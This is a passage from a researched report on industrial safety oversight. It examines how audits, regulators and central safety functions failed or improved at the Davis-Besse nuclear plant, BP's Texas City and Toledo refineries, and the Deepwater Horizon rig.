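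Plant staff usually attributed the deposits to leaking flanges above the head. A report in 2000 pointed out that nobody had found good evidence of a leaking flange, so the nozzles themselves were probably leaking. The staff who resolved the report did not address this point. An engineer also noted signs of corrosion and recommended a detailed inspection, but the task force found no record of any results.

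Quality assurance auditors had warned senior managers in 1999 that the plant was analysing the causes of its problems poorly and letting them recur. Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, later told regulators at a meeting, "As a senior team we didn't do much with that" (NRC, 2002). After the 2000 outage, the auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the head was thoroughly cleaned, but they had relied on a written report and had not looked at the head, the cleaning or the videotapes.

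Davis-Besse created its independent safety engineering group after an equipment failure in 1985. Until 1993 the group reported to the nuclear engineering manager, which tied it more closely to the plant's engineers than the NRC had wanted for such groups. It then reported to the director of nuclear assurance. In August 1999 it reviewed the plant's search for leaks and called the overall response appropriate, though it criticised the leakage procedure and how staff applied it. The NRC's task force found no improvement as a result of the review.

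Shortly before the 2000 outage, someone asked the group whether the plant could again delay making larger openings in the structure around the head. Mario DeStefano, a member of FENOC's team, told the NRC that the group seemed uneasy. The group asked whether the work could be done sooner, then agreed to the delay. The company disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its duties to quality assurance.

In July 1999 plant staff told the company review board that the air coolers would need less frequent cleaning as the inspection powder cleared. In 2001 the board said that an active leak was fouling the coolers, which the staff already knew. According to Myers, companies rarely brought such boards to a plant during an outage because everyone was too busy. But outages were the only time anyone could inspect the reactor head closely.

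FENOC's other two plants, Perry and Beaver Valley, had boards that checked the quality of engineering documents. Davis-Besse did not get one until after the discovery. It did have a board that reviewed how the plant fixed problems, but that board met about once a month and looked mainly at the most serious cases. The plant had rated the reports about the coolers and the head as less serious, so they were unlikely to reach that board.

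Employees could take complaints to an ombudsman instead of their managers. In 1998 a worker complained about breathing boric acid dust from an air cooler. Investigators confirmed the dust was there but did not find its source. The NRC's task force also learned that the ombudsman had apparently never processed a concern about how thoroughly workers had cleaned the reactor head in 2000.

### Independence, information, competence and will

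The oversight groups were not fully independent. FENOC's team found that bonuses for senior managers rewarded production more than safety, and the safety engineering group seems to have deferred to the plant when it agreed to delay the openings. When Jack Grobe, who chaired the NRC panel overseeing Davis-Besse, said that even the safety engineering group focused on production, DeStefano agreed, at least for the case his team had seen. But neither inquiry described managers making an oversight group withdraw a finding about the head. The auditors praised the cleaning in 2000 because they believed it had gone well, and they would probably have given the same praise if they had reported directly to FirstEnergy's chief executive.

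The groups' lack of information was a bigger problem, but it was mostly their own fault. The centre of the head was hard to see, largely because managers kept delaying the larger openings. But the videotapes, leak rates, cooler cleanings and rusty filters were all available, and no group put them together. The auditors could have checked the reports against a videotape. The MIT group found a similar weakness in NASA's plan for an independent authority, whose engineers would have relied on other people's analyses.

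Competence was also lacking, at least among the people whose reports the oversight groups relied on. In 1993 an industry group warned that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head. Davis-Besse had a representative on the committee that wrote the warning, but many of the plant's engineers and managers did not know about it. Some staff who took the corrosion training did not understand what red deposits meant, even though the test included a question about them. The inquiries assessed the auditors' own technical knowledge in less detail, so it is unclear whether the auditors would have recognised the problem on the tapes.

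Both managers and their critics lacked the will to pursue concerns. FENOC's team found that staff had come to assume that "issues were not serious unless they were proven to be". Space shuttle engineers had faced the same burden of proof. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC told FirstEnergy that it had treated nozzle cracking as something that "can't happen" rather than merely unlikely.

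The most serious failure seems to have been that people did not look at the evidence first-hand, followed by their reluctance to press the few concerns that were raised. Auditors gave correct warnings in 1999, but the managers who received them ignored them and passed them no further. More independence might have helped here, because an auditor with access to the board of directors could have complained to it. FENOC's team concluded that the company's written procedures would have prevented the serious damage if staff had followed them, so the procedures were not the main problem.

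### The NRC's part in the failure

The NRC could shut the reactor down and had reason to consider it in 2001. That spring, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles, which can make a nozzle break off. In August the NRC issued a bulletin asking operators of the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's refuelling outage the following spring. By the end of November, cracked nozzles had been found at every other US reactor of the same make.

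NRC staff prepared an order that would have closed Davis-Besse by the end of 2001, but never issued it. After FirstEnergy sent more information, the staff let the plant run until 16 February 2002, provided that it took extra precautions and inspected every nozzle.

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, concluded in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely because of what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He accepted one of the inspector general's five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

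The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the same decision in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). It found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, and had borrowed rules meant for licence changes without always following them. The NRC underestimated the risk, but even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. The GAO said the process "lacks credibility". Staff generally had not documented how they applied the borrowed rules, which makes it hard to settle the argument about their motives.

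An NRC official told Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that the agency would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. Critics such as NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, argued that the inspections proved that the staff who wanted the shutdown order were right. The staff were right about the cracks, and the delay added about six weeks of danger. But the delay did not cause the hole, which had been growing for much longer. An inspection at the end of December would probably have found a cavity nearly as deep.

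The NRC's earlier failures were more serious. Its senior resident inspector learned about the deposits on the head at the start of the 2000 outage, but did not tell his supervisor or follow up. The regional office regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and focused on plants with worse records. NRC inspectors looked at several symptoms of the leak separately, without asking whether they had one cause. Only a few NRC staff knew about the tests showing rapid corrosion.

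These failures support the GAO's view that the NRC should have caught the corrosion. They do not excuse FirstEnergy, whose staff saw far more of the evidence and gave the NRC incomplete information. The NRC's staff, replying to a second inspector general inquiry, about the 2000 outage, agreed that the agency had to get better at spotting such problems (Collins, 2004, *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*).

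### Fines and prosecutions

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million for several violations, some of them wilful. According to Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate penalties, $5 million of the fine was for running the reactor with a leak in its pressure boundary and $110,000 was for giving the NRC incomplete or inaccurate information.

FENOC also agreed in January 2006 to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC. Federal juries convicted two former employees of concealing information from the agency: David Geisen, who had managed design engineering at the plant, in 2007, and Andrew Siemaszko, a system engineer, in 2008. Neither went to prison. A jury acquitted a contractor who stood trial with Geisen. The NRC had separately barred Geisen from nuclear work, but an NRC tribunal overturned the ban in 2009 because the agency's staff had not proved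 that he knew the statements were false.

The criminal cases were about what people told the regulator in 2001. Nobody stood trial for the audits and reviews that missed the corrosion, most of which were careless rather than dishonest.

### Oversight before and after the 2004 restart

FirstEnergy replaced the reactor vessel head and most of the plant's senior managers. It created a corporate vice president for oversight and put Steve Loehlein, who had led its inquiry into the management failures, in charge of quality assessment at the plant. A new board checked engineering work, and a panel of mostly outside experts advised on whether the plant was ready to restart. The company also promised to give safety more weight in its bonuses. But Myers initially ran the plant while also serving as FENOC's chief operating officer, so one level of review above the plant's managers was missing.

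In a January 2002 survey, with the hole still undiscovered, 89 per cent of staff said they could raise nuclear safety concerns without fear of retaliation. By August this had fallen to 72 per cent, according to FENOC's *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002). Only 39 per cent thought that managers cared more about resolving such concerns than about cost and schedule. Yet staff were reporting problems at a much higher rate than in 2001. They may have become more willing to criticise their managers, or may have had more reason to. The January result shows that a survey can be reassuring while a serious hazard is present.

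The NRC (2004) judged that the changes had improved safety culture overall, and that a new employee concerns programme worked much better than the ombudsman had. But survey responses in some key departments were more negative in November 2003 than they had been that March, and the NRC wanted to know why before it closed the matter. There had also been a series of minor mistakes at the plant, and Grobe said there was no sound basis for believing that they were "just minor blips", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

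The NRC let Davis-Besse restart in March 2004 under an order that required regular outside assessments. After one assessment, the company's managers listed "Safety vs. Schedule Focus" as a priority for a 2005 outage, according to a plan in the NRC's files. That September the NRC (2005) reported that the plant's staff were generally finding and fixing problems but had failed to report some of them.

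In 2007 FENOC had to explain itself again, because a consultant's report conflicted with part of the company's account of the corrosion and one of its letters had appeared to endorse the report. FENOC assured the NRC that it stood by its original analysis and did not mean to suggest that a clean head would not have revealed the leak before the 2000 outage. The NRC issued another order that year, and its inspectors were still checking compliance with both orders in 2008 (NRC, 2008).

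In 2010 a planned inspection found cracked nozzles in the replacement head before leaks had seriously damaged the steel, a clear improvement on 2002. But in 2021 the NRC reported after a special inspection that the plant's emergency diesel generators had failed five times, and that there had been equipment problems and operator errors during an unplanned shutdown that July. The NRC said the public had not been in danger, according to the Toledo Blade (2021), while Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the report "deeply disturbing". These failures came 17 years after the restart, so they are weak evidence of whether the 2004 changes worked at first, but they suggest that the plant had again let problems with important equipment persist.

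## The Texas City explosion and the Baker Panel's findings on BP

An explosion at BP's largest refinery, in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180 on 23 March 2005. Unlike Davis-Besse, which had federal inspectors on site full time, the refinery had had only one planned inspection of its process safety, in 1998. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, as distinct from injuries such as slips and falls. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, modelled its inquiry on the Columbia investigation and examined BP's management as well as its equipment.

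### The overfilled tower

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the accident. While restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot (52 m) tower for more than three hours while a closed valve stopped any from leaving. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet (2.7 m). At 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet (2.4 m) of liquid, but the actual level was 158 feet (48 m). A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

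The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top, and its weight forced open three relief valves lower down. These discharged into a drum with a vent stack open to the air, a 1950s design with no flare to burn off the vapour. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were contractors working in or around office trailers, some only 121 feet (37 m) from the drum. BP's rules required managers to clear non-essential people from the area before a start-up, but nobody did so.

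The refinery's owners had passed up several chances to replace the stack with a flare. Amoco owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, and its standard required a flare or similar equipment whenever it made major modifications. In 1997 it replaced the drum and stack with similar ones. BP engineers proposed a flare connection in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. Under an arrangement like the Navy's, someone outside the refinery would have had to approve the 1997 exception to the standard.

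BP's own final report stressed that staff had not followed procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). That was true, but the problem predated the accident. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid level had risen above the gauge's range. Operators did not report it, and managers did not review the computer records that showed it.

### Who reported to whom

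Amoco had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice president. After the merger, BP saved money by breaking up the group and giving most of its work to the refineries. BP ran each refinery as a separate business, whose leader was responsible for profit, production and safety. That leader reported through refining executives to John Browne, the group chief executive in London.

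Texas City's process safety manager had four coordinators and reported to the site's health and safety manager. In an opinion piece on the accident, the forensic engineer Sean Brady describes the health and safety manager as having little understanding of process safety and little interest in learning about it. That manager concentrated on injuries, the only safety measure in their incentive scheme. The process safety manager had no reporting line to the corporate vice president for health and safety, whose office wrote standards but had no role in enforcing them.

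That office did not regard process safety as its responsibility. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, learned that from 2002 the vice president and the head of BP's technology group had an understanding that process safety was the technology group's responsibility.

Written reports also lost detail on their way up. BP's policy required each site leader to send Browne an annual safety report, but the leaders sent their reports to the refining vice president's staff, who combined them. Three major accidents killed three workers at Texas City in 2004, but the refining and marketing division's risk report to Browne for that year mentioned none of them and described "real advancements" in safety.

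### Where the warnings stopped

The process safety manager told the site's leader in September 2004 that the site was scoring poorly on process safety, although Brady thinks the manager could not directly influence the leader without a direct reporting line. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that many other warnings reached people above the site's leader.

| Warning | Who received it | What they did |
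|---|---|---|
| August 2002: a study ordered by the site's director found "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" | Site managers and London executives | Spent mainly on docks, tanks and utilities, and never did the proposed follow-up study of the process units |
| September 2003: BP auditors found the refinery in poor condition and its budgets too small for known risks | The site's director | Put remedies in the 2005 budget |
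| March 2004: BP's internal auditors reported that business units did not understand or address major hazards | The head of refining and marketing | Told site leaders to enforce rules on matters such as vehicle safety and hazardous tasks |
| August 2004: the process safety manager showed that Texas City accounted for over 90 per cent of the refining business's process safety losses that year | Site managers; refining leaders heard in September that the site was high risk | Set a site target for completing process safety tasks in early 2005 |
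| January 2005: consultants reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" among staff | Site managers, then two visiting refining vice presidents | Executives considered intervening, but did not because injury rates had improved |

Most of these warnings reached executives and went no further, though the reporting lines might suggest that they stopped with the health and safety manager. The executives had a budget to meet and a reassuring injury rate to weigh against the warnings. In late 2004, refining executives proposed cutting Texas City's budget by 25 per cent. The site's leader objected that the refinery was in poor condition, but got less than half of the cut restored.

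On 17 March 2005, the same leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004. Two days earlier, the safety department had warned in its business plan that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

### The Baker Panel

By August 2005, the Chemical Safety Board was worried enough to urge BP to commission an independent review before the accident investigation was complete. BP formed a panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its ten other members included Frank Bowman, who had directed Naval Reactors; Nancy Leveson, who had led the MIT study of NASA's technical authority; two former oil and chemical executives; a former senator; and a union official who monitored refinery safety. According to the *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman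 and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, BP paid for the panel and could comment on factual errors in its report, but did not control the content.

Under its charter, the panel was to review BP's five US refineries but not to assign blame or look for the cause of the explosion. Its members toured every refinery and held a public meeting near each one. With their staff, they interviewed more than 700 people, from hourly workers to Browne. BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with corporate managers but not on those with hourly workers.

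The panel also surveyed refinery staff and contractors, asking whether they agreed with 65 statements about process safety. About 7,450 people replied, or 72 per cent of those eligible. The questionnaire was new, so the panel could compare BP's refineries with one another but not with those of other companies.

Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries. For Texas City, the panel used an audit that BP had to commission under a settlement with its federal regulator. At the Whiting refinery in Indiana, the consultants found pressure trapped between safety devices on a tower, which they considered an imminent hazard. Operators had recorded the abnormal readings every quarter for two years, so the evidence was in the plant's records, as it was with the rusty filters at Davis-Besse.

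The panel found significant problems at all five refineries. BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its plants were under control. Staff combined the refineries' safety data before it reached the head of refining and marketing, so executives could not see from formal reports which plant was in trouble. BP had many process safety specialists but no high-ranking leader for process safety in its refining business. The board relied on what managers told it, and the panel saw "a substantial gulf" between the company's performance and its perception of that performance.

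It made ten recommendations, which asked BP to:

1. lead on process safety from the board and executive level, and set goals for it
2. create one comprehensive system for managing process risks
3. ensure that everyone from executives to contractors knows enough about process safety
4. build a trusting and open safety culture at each refinery
5. define what it expects of managers and hold them accountable
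6. give refinery managers better-coordinated specialist support
7. track early signs of trouble as well as past failures
8. audit process safety effectively
9. have the board monitor progress, with an independent monitor reporting to it every year for at least five years
10. become an industry leader in process safety.

The independent monitor would give directors a source of information outside management, which they had lacked. But none of the panel's ten recommendations called for a technical authority with the power to refuse an exception. The sixth was to support refinery managers, who would still make the decisions.

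BP had already made similar changes. After the explosion, it created a Safety and Operations function whose head, John Mogford, reported directly to Browne. The function wrote standards and ran audits, but BP said that line managers remained fully accountable for safety. The company was also giving the refineries' engineering authorities, senior engineers at each site, a "strong dotted line" reporting relationship outside refinery management. The panel praised the creation of these posts.

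It is hard to tell from later accidents how much the refineries improved. Toledo, another of the five refineries the panel reviewed, later had a fatal fire, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that investigators of that fire referred back to Texas City. However, one fire years later is weak evidence about the panel's advice.

### Hopkins's argument and the role of money

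Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who wrote a book about Texas City, thinks the company's structure was the underlying cause of such accidents. In an interview with Kerin (2024), *Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much*, he said technical staff often know a plan is too risky but answer to relatively junior business managers. Those managers have production and cost targets to meet, so the concern goes no further. Hopkins would give the specialists a separate reporting line to the chief executive. They would still work inside the business units, but more senior specialists would appraise them, and they could not earn bonuses for production, profit or cost reduction.

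Hopkins (2018), in *The use and abuse of culture*, also argues that structure produces culture, which he defines as what a group does rather than what its members value. His example is railways, where staff track every train, supervisors question late drivers, and senior managers see punctuality figures twice a day. Drivers learn that being on time matters, sometimes enough to make them speed. Culture campaigns achieve little without such a structure. A few months before the explosion, BP had trained people at Texas City to spot early signs of danger. The trainees started reporting these signs, but BP had set aside no resources to respond, and they became disillusioned.

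BP's budgets and bonuses may explain the explosion as much as its reporting lines do. Spending on the refinery began to fall long before BP decentralised safety. Annual capital spending fell by 84 per cent between 1992 and 2000, and Amoco owned the refinery for most of that time. Amoco's process safety group had the senior reporting line that Texas City later lacked, but Amoco still rebuilt the vent stack without a flare.

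Bonuses also seem to have affected how people worked. Cost accounted for half of the refinery's bonus formula and safety for a tenth, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. The formula had also included the completion of process safety tasks until BP dropped that measure in 2003. The completion rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The process safety manager linked the fall to the new formula, although BP was also reorganising the site in those years.

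Managers in the same structure could also behave differently. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut costs by 25 per cent. One refinery leader thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, while Texas City came close to the target.

Hopkins treats rewards and resources as part of structure, so he would accept much of this. The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy. A process safety chief who reported to Browne would have had to argue against cost targets that Browne had set. That chief might have been more convincing than a refinery leader asking for a bigger budget, but managers in London had already heard much of the evidence. A better reporting line would probably have helped most if it had come with the power to refuse something, such as a start-up with a broken alarm.

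### The Deepwater Horizon blowout

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killing 11 workers. Drilling belonged to BP's exploration and production division, which the Baker Panel had not examined. The panel had asked for five years of monitoring, which would have covered that date, but only at refineries. Browne, Mogford and the head of refining and marketing, who had dealt with Texas City, had all risen through exploration and production.

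Safety specialists in drilling seem to have been in much the same position as those at Texas City. *Safety culture or safety behavior?* quotes Hopkins as saying that before the blowout they "had very little power" and answered to commercial managers who tended to put production ahead of engineering. Senior managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, visited it hours before the explosion. A paper by Hopkins, summarised in *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers*, argues that these managers concentrated on slips, trips and falls instead of the hazards that could destroy the rig.

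Hopkins advised the Chemical Safety Board on both accidents, so his account of the second is not an independent check on his account of the first. If he is right, drilling specialists still answered to the same people after BP created a safety chief who reported to Browne. BP changed that only after the blowout, when it gave its safety specialists a central organisation of their own.

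## BP's central safety function after 2010

On 29 September 2010, two days before he became BP's chief executive, Bob Dudley announced a new safety organisation called Safety and Operational Risk. Its head, Mark Bly, who had led BP's investigation of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, would report directly to Dudley.

### The Safety and Operational Risk function

According to BP's *Dudley Sets Up New Safety and Risk Unit and Signals Sweeping Changes* (2010), the function would have "authority to intervene in all aspects of BP's technical activities". It would hold all operations to common standards, audit their compliance, and place its own specialists in operating units such as refineries and exploration projects.

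BP's safety chief after Texas City had also reported to the chief executive, but a spokesman said Bly's role would be stronger because he would have representatives in each business unit who could intervene if practices fell short of BP's standards (Claims Journal, 2010).

It is less clear who could stop a job. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal (2010) that specialists who found a problem could go straight to Bly, "who has the operational authority to stop it". On that account, the specialist on site could raise an alarm, but the authority to stop work was Bly's. BP said this arrangement would have prevented the Deepwater Horizon accident, because specialists could have vetoed the decisions that caused it. That assumes a specialist would have recognised the danger and persuaded Bly in time.

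The announcement also did not mention who would decide on exceptions to the common standards. If managers kept that power, the specialists could only object, as the Challenger engineers had.

BP's central safety function was fully operational by June 2011, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). BP's *Sustainability Review 2011* put the function's staff at close to 600, including people hired from the nuclear industry, chemical companies and the military. That was about one in 140 of BP's employees. Bly sat on BP's most senior executive team. Frank Bowman, a member of the Baker Panel, joined the board.

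Dudley also based all bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 on safety alone, according to Fortune's *A visit with BP's new CEO* (2011). In 2011 BP made safety one of the key indicators in each employee's appraisal. The September 2010 announcement described the pay review as the company's job and gave the new safety function no say over individual bonuses. A say over bonuses would have given its specialists some influence over managers who ignored them.

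Dudley's public comments were less consistent. In October 2010, in his first public address as chief executive, he said he did not believe BP had a safety problem, according to ProPublica's *The Questions BP Didn't Answer* (2010). He may have had lawyers and investors in mind, but BP's managers could also hear the remark.

### How embedding works

An embedded specialist works with a business team but reports to a central function. At BP, for example, a well specialist might sit with a drilling team, attend its meetings and use the same data. The central function would hire, appraise and pay the specialist, who would have only a secondary reporting line to the team's manager. The alternatives are full separation, in which specialists work elsewhere and visit or review documents, and full integration, in which they report to the manager whose work they check.

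Embedding specialists in the business solves much of the information problem because they can go and look for themselves. Separate specialists depend on what the business sends them, much as the Davis-Besse auditors relied on a written report. Local managers can still leave an unwelcome embedded specialist out of a meeting, and they have more reason to do so than with their own staff.

Integration does the least to protect specialists' loyalty to the safety function, because the manager who appraises them also answers for production and cost, as at BP before 2010. Embedding takes appraisal away from that manager, but specialists still spend every day with the people whose work they may have to stop. After a few years, they may come to share the team's view of which risks are normal. Moving specialists between sites reduces this, but each new arrival has to learn the site. If most senior posts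 are in the businesses, ambitious specialists also have a reason not to annoy the people who make those appointments.

Integration is the fastest design because one manager hears the advice and decides. Embedding provides advice nearly as fast, but a refusal can take much longer. At BP, Bly and the heads of the exploration, development and production divisions all reported to Dudley, so only he could settle a dispute between them. Full separation is slower at every stage, though this matters little for decisions that can be scheduled weeks ahead, such as a rocket launch.

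Embedding safety staff in operations therefore suits the oil and gas industry, because conditions at a well or refinery change by the hour and a reviewer elsewhere would usually hear too late. It works only if the embedded staff actually report to the central safety function. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins thought BP's did. In a passage quoted in *Safety culture or safety behavior?*, he wrote that BP had reversed its old structure and that the "voices of safety" were now "heard loud and clear in the boardroom".

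### Court orders and outside monitors

BP's American drilling subsidiary pleaded guilty in January 2013 to 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter and other crimes over the blowout, and the court put it on probation for five years. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *BP Criminal Plea Agreement*, one condition was to establish a safety organisation with the authority to intervene in or stop operations. This made Dudley's voluntary promise a legal duty for deepwater drilling.

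BP also had to accept a process safety monitor and an ethics monitor, each for four years, and an independent auditor who would report annually, according to MarineLink's *Deepwater Horizon*. The process safety monitor and the auditor dealt only with deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, according to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, so their work did not cover BP's refineries.

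The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had meanwhile suspended BP from new federal contracts. The EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) ended the suspension in March 2014 in return for five more years of obligations, including another independent auditor.

The process safety monitor delivered a report to BP and the Justice Department in July 2015. BP (2016) told the EPA that neither monitor had found any violation of the probation terms that year, and that the drilling auditor had found no failure to comply with the agreed plan. BP's own summary shows that it was doing what the court had ordered, but not how often a safety specialist had stopped a job or been overruled.

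The ethics monitor's recommendations reveal more about embedding. BP had a central ethics office as well as ethics and compliance staff in each business, called liaisons, and the monitor wanted BP to strengthen the central office's work with them. BP reset the liaisons' role in 2015 and said they had then begun to play a more significant part in advising business leaders. In the Gulf of Mexico, the central office gave the business feedback on its liaison's performance, so the business apparently appraised the liaison. If so, the liaisons reported primarily to the business, the reverse of the arrangement Dudley had announced for safety specialists.

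### BP's process safety counts

The oil industry sorts its most serious leaks into two tiers, with tier 1 the more serious. BP's *Safety* defines a tier 1 event as a loss of containment that harms a worker, causes damage through fire or explosion, affects the community, or exceeds a set quantity. BP's older reports count every loss of containment, however small.

| Measure | BP's counts |
|---|---|
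| All losses of containment | 658 in 2008, 537 in 2009, 418 in 2010, 361 in 2011 |
| Tier 1 and tier 2 events together | 62 in 2021, 39 in 2023, 38 in 2024, 27 in 2025 |
| Tier 1 events alone | 9 in 2023, 3 in 2024 |

BP says its combined tier 1 and tier 2 count generally fell over the 12 years to 2024, except in 2019. Drilling Contractor's *Environment, Social and Governance* (2026) gives the figures for 2021 and 2025. The improvement is large, but the counts are limited evidence about the safety function.

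A count of tier 1 events gives a fire that kills two people the same weight as a large leak that hurts nobody. The counts are also small enough for chance to matter. If the true rate of tier 1 events had been the same in 2023 and 2024, a split at least as uneven as nine and three would occur about one time in seven.

BP also excluded four recently acquired businesses from its 2024 safety data while it brought them into its reporting system. One of them was a Brazilian bioenergy company, where an employee died in October 2024.

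The timing also weakens the case that the function reduced losses of containment. These fell by 18 per cent in 2009 and 22 per cent in 2010, before the function was fully operational, and by 14 per cent in 2011. The reforms after Texas City might explain some of the fall. Fewer hours of work explain only part of it, since hours fell by 15 per cent between 2008 and 2011 while losses of containment fell by 45 per cent.

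Asset sales probably explain some of the later improvement. BP counts events only at sites it operates, so selling a refinery removes its future leaks from BP's record even if they continue under the new owner. BP's *Sustainability Review 2010* announced $30 billion of sales to help pay for the oil spill, and the company decided to sell its Texas City and Carson refineries. By 2024 it operated only two of the five US refineries that the Baker Panel had examined.

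Outside monitoring is a weaker explanation because it covered drilling in one region and BP's probation was due to end in January 2018. The count rose in 2019, but BP reports that it has since fallen by 60 per cent, and the monitoring should have ended before that fall.

The whole industry has also become safer. The fatality rate in oil and gas production has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1985, according to JPT's *Report Presents Complex Safety Picture as Fatalities Rise but Fatality Rate Dips*. But deaths are a different measure from leaks, and many have nothing to do with process safety. Fires, explosions and burns accounted for 41 per cent of the deaths in 2024. The industry's process safety figures come from companies that choose to submit them, and IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* warns that they may not represent the industry. It is therefore hard to tell whether BP improved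 faster than its competitors.

BP partly credits the fall since 2019 to its Safety Leadership Principles, which include speaking up and learning why mistakes happen. The central function may well have helped too, but the counts cannot separate its effect from those of the other factors. A better test would follow only the sites that BP kept throughout and compare each site's event rate before and after specialists arrived.

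### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022 a fire at the refinery BP operated near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. It was the worst accident at a BP refinery since Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes how it happened.

That morning a leak forced an emergency shutdown of one unit, which left operators with only one place to send naphtha, a highly flammable liquid. By evening they had too much, so they sent the excess to a tower in a gas plant that they had bypassed earlier in the day, but the bypass line was still open. The tower overflowed through the line into a drum that normally held only fuel gas.

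Following radio instructions from the control room, the brothers were draining the drum as fast as they could when they released the naphtha onto the ground. They may have thought it was a solution of water and amine, a chemical used to clean gas. The vapour ignited at about 6:46 p.m. Control room operators had received more than 3,700 alarms in the previous 12 hours.

BP's central safety group had written guidance on overfilled vessels. It listed acceptable protections, ranging from an alarm that an operator must answer in time to automatic equipment that stops the flow. For an overflow from the tower into the drum, the refinery relied on alarms and pressure-relief valves and had no automatic shutoff for the naphtha. The team designing the gas plant may have dropped such a shutoff in 2016. According to a note in the project's files, it was "good design", but a generic risk analysis required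 only a relief valve.

The decision not to install an automatic shut-off is the kind that a technical authority would review. The central group's standard let the refinery choose among protections of very different strength. None of the CSB's 37 findings concerns central specialists, so it is unclear whether a specialist reviewed and accepted the choice or none ever saw it.

The refinery had also had a warning in 2019, when naphtha overflowed from the same gas plant into the same drum. The investigators recommended two actions to stop a different piece of equipment from clogging, but none to prevent another overflow. Hopkins had argued in *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* (2014) that oil companies should identify the obvious precursors of a catastrophe and make a serious effort to eliminate them. An overflow into a fuel system is such a precursor, and someone with access to every refinery's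 reports should have been well placed to notice it.

Operators at Texas City had also overfilled a tower without realising it. After the explosion there, the CSB recommended automatic controls against overfilling, but it addressed the recommendation to the Texas City refinery, which BP sold in 2013. Spreading such lessons to other sites is one of the main reasons to have a central function. ExxonMobil responded to the explosion by assessing about 500 of its own vessels and found that 30 per cent needed further protection. The CSB acknowledged that a lack of industry guidance on overfilling may help explain BP's failure.

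Stop authority did not save the Morrisseys either. Refinery rules gave every worker the right and the responsibility to stop unsafe work, and some operators said they had done so before. About 25 minutes before the morning's pipe failure, an operator warned over the radio, "I don't know how much longer this pipe can take this." Nobody explicitly invoked the authority, and the unit kept running. That evening the refinery's coordinator ordered a shutdown as soon as he knew there was liquid in the fuel system, but the drum had already overflowed. One control room operator had considered the trouble a "normal upset". The CSB called stop authority a "last resort" because it requires one person to contradict a group during an emergency.

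The Baker Panel had recommended regular anonymous surveys of safety culture at each US refinery. BP told the CSB that it knew of no process safety culture assessment at Toledo since the panel's own, more than 15 years earlier. Toledo was then one of the refineries where workers had little confidence that safety came before production.

The Toledo fire shows that a company can have central experts, a written standard and a right to stop work, and still leave the decisive choice of equipment to the site. One fire cannot show that the central function failed across BP, and Toledo had unusual distractions, since BP had agreed to sell its share six weeks before the fire.

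### What remains of the function

The probation that required a safety organisation with the power to stop work was due to end in January 2018, and the EPA agreement in March 2019. BP reorganised in 2020, and it is not clear what happened to Safety and Operational Risk. The company's *Safety* page, which covers 2024, describes its operating system, its leadership principles and its rules for avoiding injuries, but does not mention a central safety function.

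The nearest successor seems to be a team called "HSE & carbon", which covers health, safety, environment and carbon emissions. BP names Fuzzy Bitar as its senior vice president. Bly was an executive vice president, so the top safety post appears to be a grade lower than in 2010 and to cover more subjects. Bitar's title does not establish whom Bitar reports to, and the *Safety* page does not give this, the number of staff, or whether specialists at the sites still have a solid reporting line to the centre.

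The answer matters more now because BP has been cutting costs. Its workforce fell from 100,500 to 93,700 in 2025 (BP, 2026). Those totals cover all jobs, so they do not show how many safety specialists left.

BP's bonus scorecard for 2025 counted both process safety events and $2 billion of cost reductions. The cost reductions had a weight of 25 per cent, half of what cost had carried at Texas City before the explosion. BP lowered the final score from 1.63 to 1.59 out of a possible 2 because of deaths during the year.

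## Named individuals with legal duties and access to the board

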